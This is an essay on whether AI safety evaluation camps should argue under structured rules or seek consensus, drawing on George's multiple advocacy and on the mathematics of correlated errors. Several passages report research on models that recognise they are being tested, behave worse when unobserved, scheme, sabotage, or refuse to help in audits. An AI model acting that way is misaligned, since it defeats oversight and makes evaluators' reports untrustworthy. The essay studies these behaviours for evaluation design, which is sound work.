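# Should AI safety teams keep rival evaluation methods in structured conflict or seek consensus?

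## The proposal and the disagreements it concerns

Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, people inside and outside the company try to judge how much harm it could do. They come from different fields and disagree about what counts as evidence. Some test what the model can do. Others watch how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, study its internal computations, write an argument that it is safe enough, or estimate harm from past data and theory. A methodological camp is a group of evaluators who agree on what counts as good evidence about a model's risk. An organisation that hears from several camps can keep them apart and make them argue under rules, or ask them to work toward one shared view.

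### Who judges, and what depends on it

The developer's own evaluation team usually sees a model first and knows most about its training. Some companies add internal reviewers who did not build the model or run the tests. Outside non-profits do similar work with less access. One of them, the American evaluation group METR, describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Governments also have testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that under California's Senate Bill 53, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims.

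Evaluators' judgments inform decisions about safeguards, access and timing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists options such as adding technical protections, restricting who may use a model, delaying release and investigating further. Some developers stop release or even development after a bad result, while others move to the next in a series of levels, each requiring stricter security. Companies also decide whether their own staff may use a model, often long before the public can, and outsiders know little about how they make that choice. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that, until recently, outside testers often received only the final version shortly before release. Their findings came too late to prevent any harm the model might already have done inside the company.

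### Five ways of judging risk

Testing for dangerous capabilities begins with a threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has promised to act. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 puts a model at its "High" level for cyber risk if the model can automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Evaluators set the model such tasks and count its successes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it tried. A model may fail a test because it did not try, or because the testers gave it too few attempts, too little computing power or poor tools. A failure is therefore much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a success is that the model has it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the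 worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that success in a test also reveals little about when a model would attempt the task in use.

Behavioural auditors study what a model tends to do by building scenarios in which it could cheat, sabotage or escape control, and counting how often it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. Another AI model simulated the users and tools. The team found no sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help. An automatic grader flagged a few runs, but people read a sample of these and found that every flag in it was a false alarm.

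Souly and colleagues acknowledge several ways a bad model could have passed. It might misbehave only when very confident of escaping notice, or in response to a trigger nobody tried. It might also suspect that it was being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models, mentioned that possibility in 26.5 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. Discarding such runs only partly helps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 audits per model, and the developer excluded those in which a judge model concluded that the audited model had noticed the test. Audits in which the model noticed but didn't say so would still be counted. This is a practical worry because *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested.

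One answer is to examine a model's internals for patterns that correspond to, for example, deception or the belief that it is being tested. The aim is to learn whether a model "does the right thing for the right reason", as a summary in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* puts it. But it is hard to identify what a pattern represents. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a warning by Levinstein and Herrmann that a probe, a small program trained to detect truthfulness from a model's internals, may have learned to detect something as simple as the word "not". Outside evaluators also need deep access to the model for this work, and companies fear that someone will steal it.

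A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence attached to each step. A risk report is a similar document in which a developer argues how much risk its model poses. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The company argued that such harm would require the model to match a top human's skill at stealth and to understand its own situation, and that tests showed it fell short. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same published argument and tests and were more doubtful. They thought the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the ability in real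 use.

They also attacked the premise about stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars after one faulty software change, though nobody was hiding anything. The loss was accidental, so it does not refute a claim about deliberate harm, but it shows how much damage a single accepted change can do. A safety case is open to this kind of objection wherever its writers did not think of a route to harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) holds that nobody can list all the hazards of AI in advance.

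Forecasters start from how often harm already happens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that one succeeds, and the damage per success. It does this calculation with and without AI and takes the difference. The result depends on the inputs. The paper starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime losses, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, it found too little evidence to support any number.

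Where past data run out, forecasters use theory to predict what capable systems will do, so their conclusions depend on the theory they choose. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that researchers see different dangers in the same curves of improving performance because they hold different assumptions about intelligence, which few of them state. Those who think of intelligence as one general capacity expect superintelligence, while those who think of it as many separate skills expect a range of separate problems.

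### One model, five verdicts

Suppose a company wants to sell access to an invented model, Heron, to anyone with an account. All five camps receive the same file:

- Heron broke into a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The company's threshold is 5.
- In 300 behaviour audits it sabotaged nothing.
- Researchers found an internal signal that seems to mean "this is a test". It was strong in 200 of the 300 audits.
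- A monitoring program caught 97 of 100 attacks that staff staged with Heron's help.
- Criminals make about 10,000 attacks a year of the relevant type. One in a hundred succeeds, at a cost of 200,000 dollars.

The capability tester blocks general release because Heron exceeds the capability threshold. The behaviour auditor finds no reason in Heron's conduct to block it. If the audits are independent and resemble real use, 300 clean runs put the true rate of sabotage below about 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. The examiner of internals discards the 200 runs where the signal was strong. The remaining 100 clean runs allow a rate of up to about 3 in 100, and they count only if the signal detects every case in which Heron suspects a test, so this camp wants to suppress the signal and run the audits again. The writer of the safety case would sell only to vetted customers, because the argument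 for release depends on the monitor and company staff are a poor stand-in for patient criminals. The forecaster assumes that Heron raises the success rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent, which increases yearly harm from 20 to 30 million dollars. The forecaster would release Heron because this increase is small compared with the existing total. A colleague who forecasts from theory would not release it, because no past data cover a model with hidden aims.

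Not all of these verdicts conflict. The tester and the auditor do not contradict each other, since the tester asks what Heron can do and the auditor asks what it tends to do. The auditor and the examiner of internals do disagree, about how much evidence 300 clean runs provide. Their crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on the matter in dispute, is whether Heron behaves worse with the signal suppressed. An experiment could answer that. No experiment will settle the disagreement between the tester and the forecaster, who differ over whether a threshold should track ability or added harm. Real companies differ on this too. Anterola and colleagues show that OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold depends on ability and Google DeepMind's on additional expected harm, so the same skill can cross the first threshold without crossing the second.

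### The two proposals

Under the first proposal, each camp keeps its own budget, its own access to the model and a guaranteed hearing before whoever decides. This is structured conflict, meaning disagreement under rules that set who argues, with what resources, in front of whom and when the argument ends. The case for it rests largely on correlated errors, the mistakes that different evaluators tend to make together because they share data, tools or assumptions. For example, Souly and colleagues built their behaviour audit on a tool called Petri, the Beam developers used a version of the same tool, and both used AI models as auditors and graders. If both teams clear a model, that is therefore weaker evidence than two independent clearances. A camp that works from other evidence, and has a reason to look for problems, may catch what both audits miss. Early discussion could also make evaluators'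 judgments less independent, which is why Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers form their own judgment before talking to each other.

Defenders of the second proposal, a single joint assessment, can reply that risk depends on several factors, and no single camp studies them all. Heron's skill at breaking into networks matters more if the monitor is weak, and less if only vetted customers can use Heron. A busy executive given five separate verdicts has to combine them, or can pick the one that suits the launch date. Outsiders also lose when every company measures differently. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, partly because a company with lax triggers puts pressure on stricter rivals to match it. Under their plan, any company could still be stricter. But there is no agreed method yet for combining the evidence. Ziosi and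 colleagues list merging test results, usage data and incident reports into one risk model as an unsolved problem.

Keeping camps separate does not by itself make them argue. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares papers from AI ethics and AI safety, two research communities with a history of friction. About three quarters of the papers on each side demand that safety claims be grounded in evidence. But work on evaluation was most common where the fields simply coexisted, appearing in 67 per cent of those papers, compared with 49 per cent of the papers that tried to connect the fields and 34 per cent of the openly confrontational ones. Both communities were making much the same complaint, often without engaging each other. It is therefore worth asking of any arrangement whether disagreement exists, whether anyone has organised it, and whether it can change a decision.

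### Three meanings of consensus

Consensus is agreement reached by discussion, whether in belief, on the wording of a text or on a decision. In the Heron case, agreement in belief would mean that all five camps put roughly the same probability on serious harm. They could still disagree about release if one camp thought a 2 per cent chance tolerable and another did not. They could also agree on a decision while believing different things. For example, the capability tester fears criminals while the examiner of internals fears Heron itself, yet both would accept a month's delay with access for vetted customers only.

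People can sign a text without agreeing with all of it. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, note in their paper that authorship does not necessarily mean endorsing the whole. That is sensible for a survey of open problems, where readers mainly want a fair overview. It would be a poor basis for releasing a model, because people whose estimates of the risk differ widely can all accept a sentence such as "the risk is low but uncertain". A body that needs a decision may need only a rule for who decides once everyone has spoken, rather than agreed wording.

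### Procedures that are easy to confuse

In devil's advocacy, a team appoints someone to criticise a plan without proposing another. The critic would attack the case for releasing Heron whatever he privately thought of it. In dialectical inquiry, supporters of the plan debate supporters of a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. One team might argue for open release, assuming the monitor works, and another for release only to vetted customers, assuming it fails.

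The political scientist Alexander George designed multiple advocacy for presidents and their foreign-policy advisers. Advisers argue for views they actually hold in front of the decision-maker, while a neutral manager, called the custodian, keeps the debate balanced and pushes no policy. This reliance on sincere dissent distinguishes multiple advocacy from devil's advocacy, in which a critic is assigned to object.

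In red-teaming, testers try to make Heron misbehave or to get past its safeguards, then list the failures they find. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree conduct a joint study after settling what evidence would change their minds. The auditor and the examiner of internals could collaborate this way on the suppressed signal.

### Yardsticks

Six measures help in comparing these arrangements, and an arrangement can do well on one and badly on another. Hazards caught is the share of real dangers that the evaluators find. This share is hard to know except in experiments where someone planted the faults, or in past cases where the damage has already happened. False alarms are the harmless things the evaluators flag, like the runs that the UK institute's grader mistook for sabotage. These two measures should be read together, because a panel that objects to every model will catch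 every hazard but also raise false alarms.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10 per cent chance will happen. Rare disasters provide too few cases to check this directly. Decision quality is how well a choice fitted what people could have known at the time. The outcome alone is a poor guide to decision quality, because a reckless release may turn out fine.

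An otherwise good procedure can take too long to be usable. The review by Barrett and colleagues took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, and included only one round of criticism, with no formal reply from the developer. The last criterion is whether people are willing to carry out the decision. If the executive sells Heron only to vetted customers, the engineers who argued for open release still have to build the vetting process, and they may do it badly if they are unwilling.

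## Theory: Alexander George's multiple advocacy

A president depends on advisers who disagree and who each know only part of the problem. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that presidents should manage and use those disagreements. Richard Nixon's White House was then moving the other way, having made a central staff under Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, the main place for reviewing foreign-policy options. Kissinger had earlier complained in print about the role of bureaucratic politics in policy.

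### Why George did not trust open bargaining

Government departments argue with each other even when nobody organises the argument, and the political economist Charles Lindblom saw advantages in this. In what he called partisan mutual adjustment, each party adapts to the moves of the others, sometimes without communicating with them, and this can produce a workable policy that nobody planned.

George objected to this because the strongest bargainer may not have the best case. A department may win because its head has the president's trust, because it will have to carry out the policy, or because it has allies in Congress. He cites the defence analyst Henry Rowen, who observed that bargaining power does not necessarily go to whoever has the relevant information.

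Bargaining can also keep a question from reaching the president. In an example that George takes from the political scientist I. M. Destler, only the US Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. Yet neither the secretary of defence nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending that the country give them up. The White House ordered a formal study, which helped bring the matter to Nixon, and he renounced the weapons.

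That example supports central control, and George kept some central control in what he called a "mixed system". The departments argue for different options, and the executive decides after hearing them. If no department will argue for an option worth considering, the custodian finds an outsider who will.

The advisers therefore never have to agree. George discusses an experiment in which Joseph Bower simulated 58 investment committees of three Harvard business students each. Members had the same goals in some committees and different goals in others. Conflict could help a committee solve its problem, but severe conflict made it less likely to reach any decision. However, Bower's committees had to decide unanimously or by majority. George suggested that a group whose leader decides after hearing the argument might keep the benefit of conflict and avoid the deadlock. Much of the case for multiple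 advocacy depends on this conjecture, which Bower had not tested.

### Conditions and malfunctions

The first of George's three conditions is that no side should have a large advantage in influence, competence, information, analytical staff or skill at persuasion. Giving each department one seat does not achieve this if some send senior people and others send juniors. The second is that the executive must take part, because nobody else can correct an imbalance between powerful departments. Presidents have not always done so. Burke (2024) records in *The National Security Advisor and Staff* that Truman attended only 12 of the 57 National Security Council meetings held before the Korean War, but 64 of the remaining 71 once the war had begun.

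The last condition is time for debate. Crises severely limit that time, just when a president most needs to hear several sides. George cites simulations in which people in a crisis sought and considered fewer options, although they searched harder under moderate stress than under none.

He then examined past American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation, looking for places where the process had failed. By a malfunction he meant a failure to do what a careful decision-maker would do: find information and options, weigh them, and choose. He identified nine:

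1. The executive and the advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and how to respond. They stop looking for alternatives.
2. Advisers disagree in front of the executive, but over too narrow a range. They may debate how to intervene and never whether to. Staff can also fake a choice by setting weak "straw man" options beside the one they want.
3. Nobody argues for an unpopular option, so it disappears before anyone has examined it.
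4. Advisers settle their differences among themselves and bring the executive a unanimous recommendation. The executive never hears the losing arguments.
5. Advisers agree privately that the executive must face a hard decision, but nobody tells him. By one account, Truman's advisers feared in November 1950 that General MacArthur's advance in Korea would bring China into the war, yet did not press Truman to change his orders. Dean Acheson, then secretary of state, later qualified that account.
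6. The executive depends on a single channel of information. In the Dominican crisis of 1965, Washington made a deliberate effort to find another source only after it had decided to intervene openly.
7. Only the advocates of a plan have checked its main assumptions. The planners of the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961 largely judged their own work.
8. The executive asks for opinions on a plan he favours and hears a serious doubt, but does not ask anyone qualified to look into it.
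9. A consensus among the advisers impresses the executive, who does not ask how firm it is, how they reached it or whether the evidence supports it.

Three of these failures are forms of consensus: advisers agree too early, they settle their differences out of the executive's hearing, or nobody checks their grounds for agreeing. George did not object to advisers agreeing after a real examination. He also thought disagreement was not enough, since advisers can argue fiercely about the wrong range of options.

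The list comes from one class of decisions, and George admitted he needed a broader empirical base to know where else it applied. He also chose many of the cases because they had gone badly. Without a comparable set of successes, nobody can tell how often the same faults occur in decisions that turn out well.

### The custodian

George wanted one official, the president's special assistant for national security affairs (now called the national security adviser), to be clearly responsible for catching these faults. This custodian would strengthen weak advocates, recruit someone to argue for a missing option, open new channels of information and arrange independent checks of a plan's assumptions. His model was Robert Cutler, a Boston banker who ran the National Security Council process for Eisenhower. With one exception, Eisenhower's special assistants were not experts in foreign or defence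 policy, and they had little independent power.

The custodian should not hold any of four other jobs, because each creates a conflict of roles. A policy adviser wants one side to win. A public spokesman has to defend existing policies that the debate may need to reopen. Someone who guards the president's personal power has a motive to keep embarrassing arguments away from him. Someone who carries out past decisions has a stake in those decisions being right.

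McGeorge Bundy, who held the post under Kennedy and Johnson, illustrates the first conflict. When Johnson had to decide on a proposed NATO nuclear force, Bundy stepped in to protect the president's options, according to one account. Others describe him as a concealed opponent of the force who had been waiting for a chance to act against it. If colleagues cannot tell which of these a custodian is, they have reason to stop trusting him with their arguments. Pfiffner's *Presidential Decision Making* (2005) describes how advisers who doubt that the broker will represent them fairly find private routes to the president.

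Later writers have ranked the dangers differently. Burke considers getting involved in operations and implementation the riskiest addition to the job. Pfiffner would let the broker give advice, as long as it does not unfairly undercut anyone else's. In early 2026 Marco Rubio was both national security adviser and secretary of state, so the question is still practical. AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, blamed weak coordination by the National Security Council for several mistakes that year, including a shutdown of airspace over El Paso after two departments deployed anti-drone technology without consulting others. But the council had also lost staff and expertise, so these mistakes are poor evidence about the double role itself.

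### Destler's objections

The journal printed a reply from Destler in the same issue, followed by a rejoinder from George. Destler (1972), in *Comment*, complained that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid very little attention to how the custodian would get the power to perform it. Cutler was not a useful model, because he seemed to have had far less influence than George's scheme required.

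The Truman years support Destler on this. The council's executive secretaries had no real authority beyond managing the paperwork, and Burke describes departments increasingly sending their drafts straight to the council, bypassing its staff. Clashes and delays followed. In George's article, the president takes part and visibly gives the custodian responsibility for the process, which answers Destler's worry only in part. Destler thought that an official needed close contact with the president, and his confidence, to settle matters as he would, and an official that close will find it hard not to become an adviser.

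Destler next considered what happens after a decision. He borrowed a distinction between the contest that leads to a decision and the "action games" that follow, in which departments shape what the government actually does. Kissinger complained that he had to spend considerable time making sure people carried out presidential orders. If the custodian may not supervise implementation, someone else must, and a department that lost the debate may still get its way during implementation. George recognised part of this problem when he noted that responsibility for carrying out a policy gives an adviser more influence. But his remedy covers only the debate before the decision.

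Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, who said that a president choosing between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers. He will hesitate to overrule a cabinet member whose prestige is at stake, and he will listen more to the person who must carry out the decision than to a bystander, so giving advisers equal speaking time does not give them equal influence. George accepted that the quality of a decision can conflict with its acceptance by those who execute it. He agreed with the management scholar Victor Vroom that quality should weigh heavily in strategic decisions that cannot be reversed. This gives the president a way to handle the conflict, but it does not protect him if his decision offends the cabinet.

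Destler himself preferred a team led by the secretary of state, which could respond to the president and also influence daily operations. Decades later, Daalder and Destler's *In the Shadow of the Oval Office* (2009) said that a national security adviser must give the president confidential advice and still earn a reputation as an honest broker, a combination that George wanted to forbid.

### How the theory fared in practice

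Decision-making in Jimmy Carter's first two years as president came close to George's design. In his 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens examined four decisions from that period: the proposal for deep cuts in nuclear arms, the war in the Horn of Africa, the establishment of normal relations with China, and the response to the fall of the Shah of Iran. He judged the design's basic principles sound but disputed several of its rules.

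When Carter's advisers held similar views, the system did not produce a range of options. Moens found that the custodian could then improve the debate by joining it, which George had ruled out. He also thought George was too strict about the custodian's diplomacy and public speaking. In his view, the system broke down for a narrower reason: the custodian stopped protecting the free flow of information and open participation by the other advisers.

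That custodian was Zbigniew Brzezinski. Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, uses the same four cases to show him changing from a broker into an advocate. This could support George's stricter rule, since a custodian who starts arguing to fill a gap may not stop. Moens argues that the custodian's advice should remain an exception, and that the president should appoint advisers with a reasonable range of opinions from the start. The second suggestion seems safer because it removes the need for the custodian to take a side.

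A later case gives more support for combining the roles of broker and advocate. *The Role of the National Security Advisor and the 2006 Iraq Strategy Review* (2014) tested whether pressing for a policy ruins an honest broker. It found that Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's adviser, improved the process as a broker while also connecting the problem to new policy ideas. This one success does not show that most people could do both, but it does show that the conflict George feared is avoidable.

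Multiple advocacy has also been tried outside foreign policy. *Presidential Decision Making* (Porter, 1982) gives an inside account of the Economic Policy Board, a cabinet-level body that advised President Ford. Roger Porter compared multiple advocacy with centralised management and with "adhocracy", in which a president relies more on improvised arrangements than on regular channels. In the system he favoured, as Time summarised it, a senior aide with no attachment to a policy or constituency collects advice from every department with a stake in the decision and distils the main arguments. The president then hears a few senior advisers debate face to face. Economic questions tend to recur and often allow weeks of preparation, so they meet George's condition about time more easily than a military crisis does. Porter's closeness to the board gave him detailed knowledge of it, but may also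 have made him less detached in judging it.

None of this shows that the structure of advice improves outcomes. *Foreign-Policy Advising* (Haney, 2005) reports a survey of international crises by Herek, Janis and Huth, which found that decisions with more defects in the process were more likely to fail. That is the best support here for George's approach of looking for malfunctions, but it is weaker support for his particular remedy, because a process can avoid defects without formal advocates or a custodian. Historians may also look harder for defects when they know that a policy failed. Haney's own research found that presidents build hybrids of the textbook models to suit themselves, which makes it hard to compare the pure models.

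Pfiffner contrasts Eisenhower's decision in 1954 to keep ground troops out of Vietnam, after an open debate, with Johnson's escalation in 1965, after a much narrower one. Yet George noted that none of the participants in the vigorous 1954 debate had an adequate analysis to argue from, so the good debate and the good decision both rested on poor evidence. Pfiffner also quotes Eisenhower's remark that organisation "cannot of course make a successful leader out of a dunce". In 2005, Pfiffner still listed as an open question whether case studies could link staff structures to better or worse results.

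The leader's temperament matters too. David Mitchell objects that presidents choose advisory systems to fit how they process information and deal with conflict, so a president given multiple advocacy may be unable to work with it. In *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, George and Eric Stern describe excessive conformity and destructive conflict among advisers as two dangers for a president. A leader who dislikes argument may avoid destructive conflict by allowing too much conformity.

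### Applying the system to a model release

For Heron, the invented model with five conflicting verdicts, the executive is whoever can stop the release, usually the chief executive or a committee the chief executive controls. The advocates are the five camps and the product team. The product team should take part because open release is a real option with benefits, and someone who believes in it should argue for it.

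Each camp must also argue for an option and not only present its findings. The two forecasters, who reached opposite verdicts, need separate hearings.

Choosing the custodian is harder. The head of safety understands the evidence best but probably has a view on the answer. Whoever writes the company's public safety report will have to defend what the company has already published. A chief of staff who protects the chief executive's standing with investors acts as George's political guard, and the head of deployment is an implementer. An internal reviewer who neither built nor tested the model is the closest fit, as long as that person runs the debate and gives no verdict. Reviewers who recommend for or against release become advocates, and someone else should then manage the process.

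An outsider would be more neutral, but Destler's objection applies fully, because staff can ignore someone who has no say over their budgets or schedules. A workable compromise might be for the board to appoint a senior employee whom only it can remove, and to give that person written authority to postpone the meeting if a camp has not had its access. This goes beyond George's proposal, in which the custodian depended on the president's backing.

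Suppose the company appoints such a person three weeks before the planned launch. She learns that the capability testers have had the model for six weeks and the examiners of internals for four days, so she gives the examiners more time and computing power. She notices that the behaviour auditor and the examiners rely on the same 300 audits, a single channel of information, and orders a fresh set from a team with different tools. Company staff designed all 100 attacks on the monitoring program, so she hires outsiders to attack it. When she hears that the camps have privately settled on a month of vetted access, she asks them to present the compromise along with the arguments each gave up to reach it.

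At the meeting she would also want someone to ask naive questions. George observed that experts often tacitly agree not to challenge one another's expertise, and he doubted that the leader could make up for this. A specialist in model internals could ask the capability tester why the threshold is 5 successes in 10 attempts rather than 3. The chief executive then decides and gives reasons, and the participants don't have to pretend to agree.

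### Where the comparison breaks down

George designed his system for an executive who wants to choose well but lacks a full picture. A chief executive who has the full picture may still have a strong reason to ignore part of it. Suppose that open release would bring in 300 million dollars more this year than vetted access. The 10 million dollars in extra harm that the forecaster estimates would fall almost entirely on people outside the company, as would the much larger losses that the other camps fear. Presidents have personal stakes too, and multiple advocacy doesn't change the executive's motives in either setting. A company could commission a study of the risks and then ignore it. Haney recounts a report that a Pentagon officer was assigned in 2001 to study what could go wrong with removing Saddam Hussein and found that nobody cared about the answer.

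One remedy is to take part of the decision away from the executive. Directors whose pay does not depend on the launch could hold a veto, or the company could commit in advance to withholding any model that crosses a threshold. Either measure would let disagreement change a decision against the executive's wishes. George never intended this, since in his theory the president always makes the final choice.

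Advocates in an AI company are also weaker than a president's advisers. A secretary of defence has a department, a budget that Congress votes on and allies outside the White House. The chief executive can cut a safety team's budget, and the company can decline to renew an outside evaluator's access. Giving advocates equal resources for one debate does not remove their fear of losing those resources before the next. The camps may also differ less than their job titles suggest if they trained in the same laboratories and use the same tools, in which case Moens's finding about Carter's like-minded advisers would apply.

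A company can also usually take more time to decide than a president in a crisis, who cannot tell a foreign army to wait. It can postpone a launch, although competitors may make the delay expensive. How much time it spends should depend on whether it can undo its choice. It can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded. George's advice to put quality ahead of acceptance and speed applies most strongly to releasing a model for download.

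Finally, George's advisers disagreed mainly about what the government should do, while the camps disagree in large part about what the evidence shows. If Heron's auditor and examiner of internals debated the 300 clean audits, the more fluent speaker might win, but they would learn more from the experiment with the suppressed signal. A custodian in an AI company would therefore need the power, which George's custodian lacked, to stop the debate and have both sides run more experiments.

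## Theory: when disagreement improves a group's judgment

George argued from historical cases that leaders gain from hearing advisers who disagree. Statisticians and philosophers of science have used mathematical models to study when variety within a group makes its judgment more accurate, and by how much. These models leave out most of what goes on in a meeting, but their assumptions are precise, so anyone can check whether the evaluators in an AI company meet them.

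### Averaging different estimates

Suppose three camps estimate how many successful attacks criminals would carry out in a year with the help of Heron, the invented model. They answer 20, 40 and 75, and the true number turns out to be 50. The average of the answers is 45, so its error is 5 and its squared error is 25. The camps' own squared errors are 900, 100 and 625, which average 541.7. The variance of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from 45, is 516.7. These quantities always stand in the same relation:

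squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

25 = 541.7 − 516.7

Averaging works here because the two low answers partly cancel the high one. The social scientist Scott Page popularized this identity, which is known as the diversity prediction theorem. It follows from algebra and holds for any set of numbers. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the estimates need not be independent.

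More disagreement can come with more error, because changing one estimate usually changes both terms on the right of the equation. If the third camp had answered 120 instead of 75, the variance would have more than tripled, to 1,866.7, and the squared error of the average would have risen from 25 to 100. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes this objection to Page, with an example in which diversity more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold.

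The guarantee is also modest. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the squared error of the average never exceeds the members' average squared error, but that the average can still do worse than most members. If the true value is 50 and three camps answer 48, 52 and 95, their average is 65, which is further off than two of the three answers.

*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) extends the identity to debate by applying it before and after a discussion and subtracting the first result from the second. The change in the average individual squared error equals the change in the squared error of the group's average plus the change in variance. Suppose the camp that answered 75 is persuasive, and after an hour the three answers are 65, 70 and 75. The participants have become more accurate on average, since the average individual squared error has fallen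 from 541.7 to 416.7, but the squared error of the group's average has risen from 25 to 400.

Discussion can also pull everyone toward the truth, and we can't tell from the algebra which will happen. The identity does support collecting the numbers separately and averaging them, which takes little effort. A company could do that without structured conflict and without asking people to believe the same thing.

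### When evaluators make the same mistakes

How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose each of n evaluators is right on average, with errors of typical size σ (the standard deviation), and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one evaluator's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 means that they err in step. The variance of the average estimate is then

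σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If each evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 10, a single evaluator's estimate has a variance of 100. Averaging three evaluators reduces the variance to 33.3 if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 73.3 if the correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, adding more evaluators helps little, because the variance can't fall below 60. Two evaluators with uncorrelated errors would have a variance of 50, which is lower than a hundred correlated evaluators could achieve.

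A shared bias is worse still. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) covers judges who are biased as well as correlated. If every camp underestimates the harm by 8 on average, the group's average is also 8 too low. This adds 64 (8 squared) to the group's expected squared error, no matter how many camps there are.

Evaluators can also make their errors correlated by listening to each other. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes people taking turns to guess whether a bag holds more red or more blue marbles. Each privately draws three marbles and hears the earlier guesses. Suppose you are fourth, you have drawn two blue and one red, and the three people before you all said red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels your evidence, and the second guess tips you slightly toward red. You say red, and so does everyone after you, for the same reason. The group can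 end up wrong even when its combined draws favored the right answer. Groups in laboratory experiments have wasted information in much this way.

The marble players hear each other's guesses but never see the marbles those guesses are based on. Camps that report in turn and give only their verdicts are in a similar position. Barrett and colleagues advise forming a judgment before talking, which guards against this. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes that reviewers record their judgments first. His reviewers are AI agents that assess scientific work, and they may share a model and training data even when they seem separate. He doesn't measure how strongly this correlates their judgments, but the concern also applies to the AI auditors and graders that evaluators already use.

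### Two teams that can each stop a release

Evaluators often have to give a yes or no, and correlation between their errors then affects both missed hazards and false alarms. Suppose 5 per cent of models are hazardous, and an evaluation team misses 30 per cent of the hazardous models and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The company adds a second team with the same error rates and lets either team stop a release.

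A hazard now gets through only if both teams miss it. With independent errors the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. With correlation ρ it is 0.3² + ρ × 0.3 × 0.7, which comes to 19.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.5. False alarms go the other way, since either team can raise one. For 1,000 models, 50 of them hazardous, the expected numbers are:

| Arrangement | Hazards missed | False alarms |
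|---|---|---|
| One team | 15 (30%) | 95 (10%) |
| Two teams, independent errors | 4.5 (9%) | 180.5 (19%) |
| Two teams, correlation 0.5 | 9.75 (19.5%) | 137.75 (14.5%) |

If the teams' errors are independent, the second team prevents 10.5 misses and adds 85.5 false alarms, or about 8.1 false alarms for each miss prevented. A correlation of 0.5 halves both numbers, to 5.25 and 42.75, so the ratio stays the same. Before counting salaries, the second team is therefore worth adding at either correlation only if a miss does more than about 8.1 times as much harm as a false alarm. Counting salaries makes a correlated team worse value than an independent one, because it is paid the same for half the effect.

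In the example from George's theory, open release of Heron was worth 300 million dollars a year more than vetted access, or 25 million a month. If a false alarm loses one month of that value, a second team is worth having when a missed hazard would cost more than about 200 million dollars, or about eight times as much as a false alarm. An executive who ignores costs to outsiders may never estimate the cost of a miss that high. The threshold also depends heavily on how common hazards are. If 20 per cent of models were hazardous instead of 5, a miss would need to cost only 1.7 times as much as a false alarm.

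The decision rule matters at least as much as the number of teams. When the default is to launch, requiring consensus means that both teams must agree to stop a release. If their errors are independent, the company would then miss 51 per cent of hazards, far more than with one team, though false alarms would fall to 1 per cent. Teams that share their evidence should do better, since one may convince the other, but adding a second team and requiring unanimity probably still makes the company less safe.

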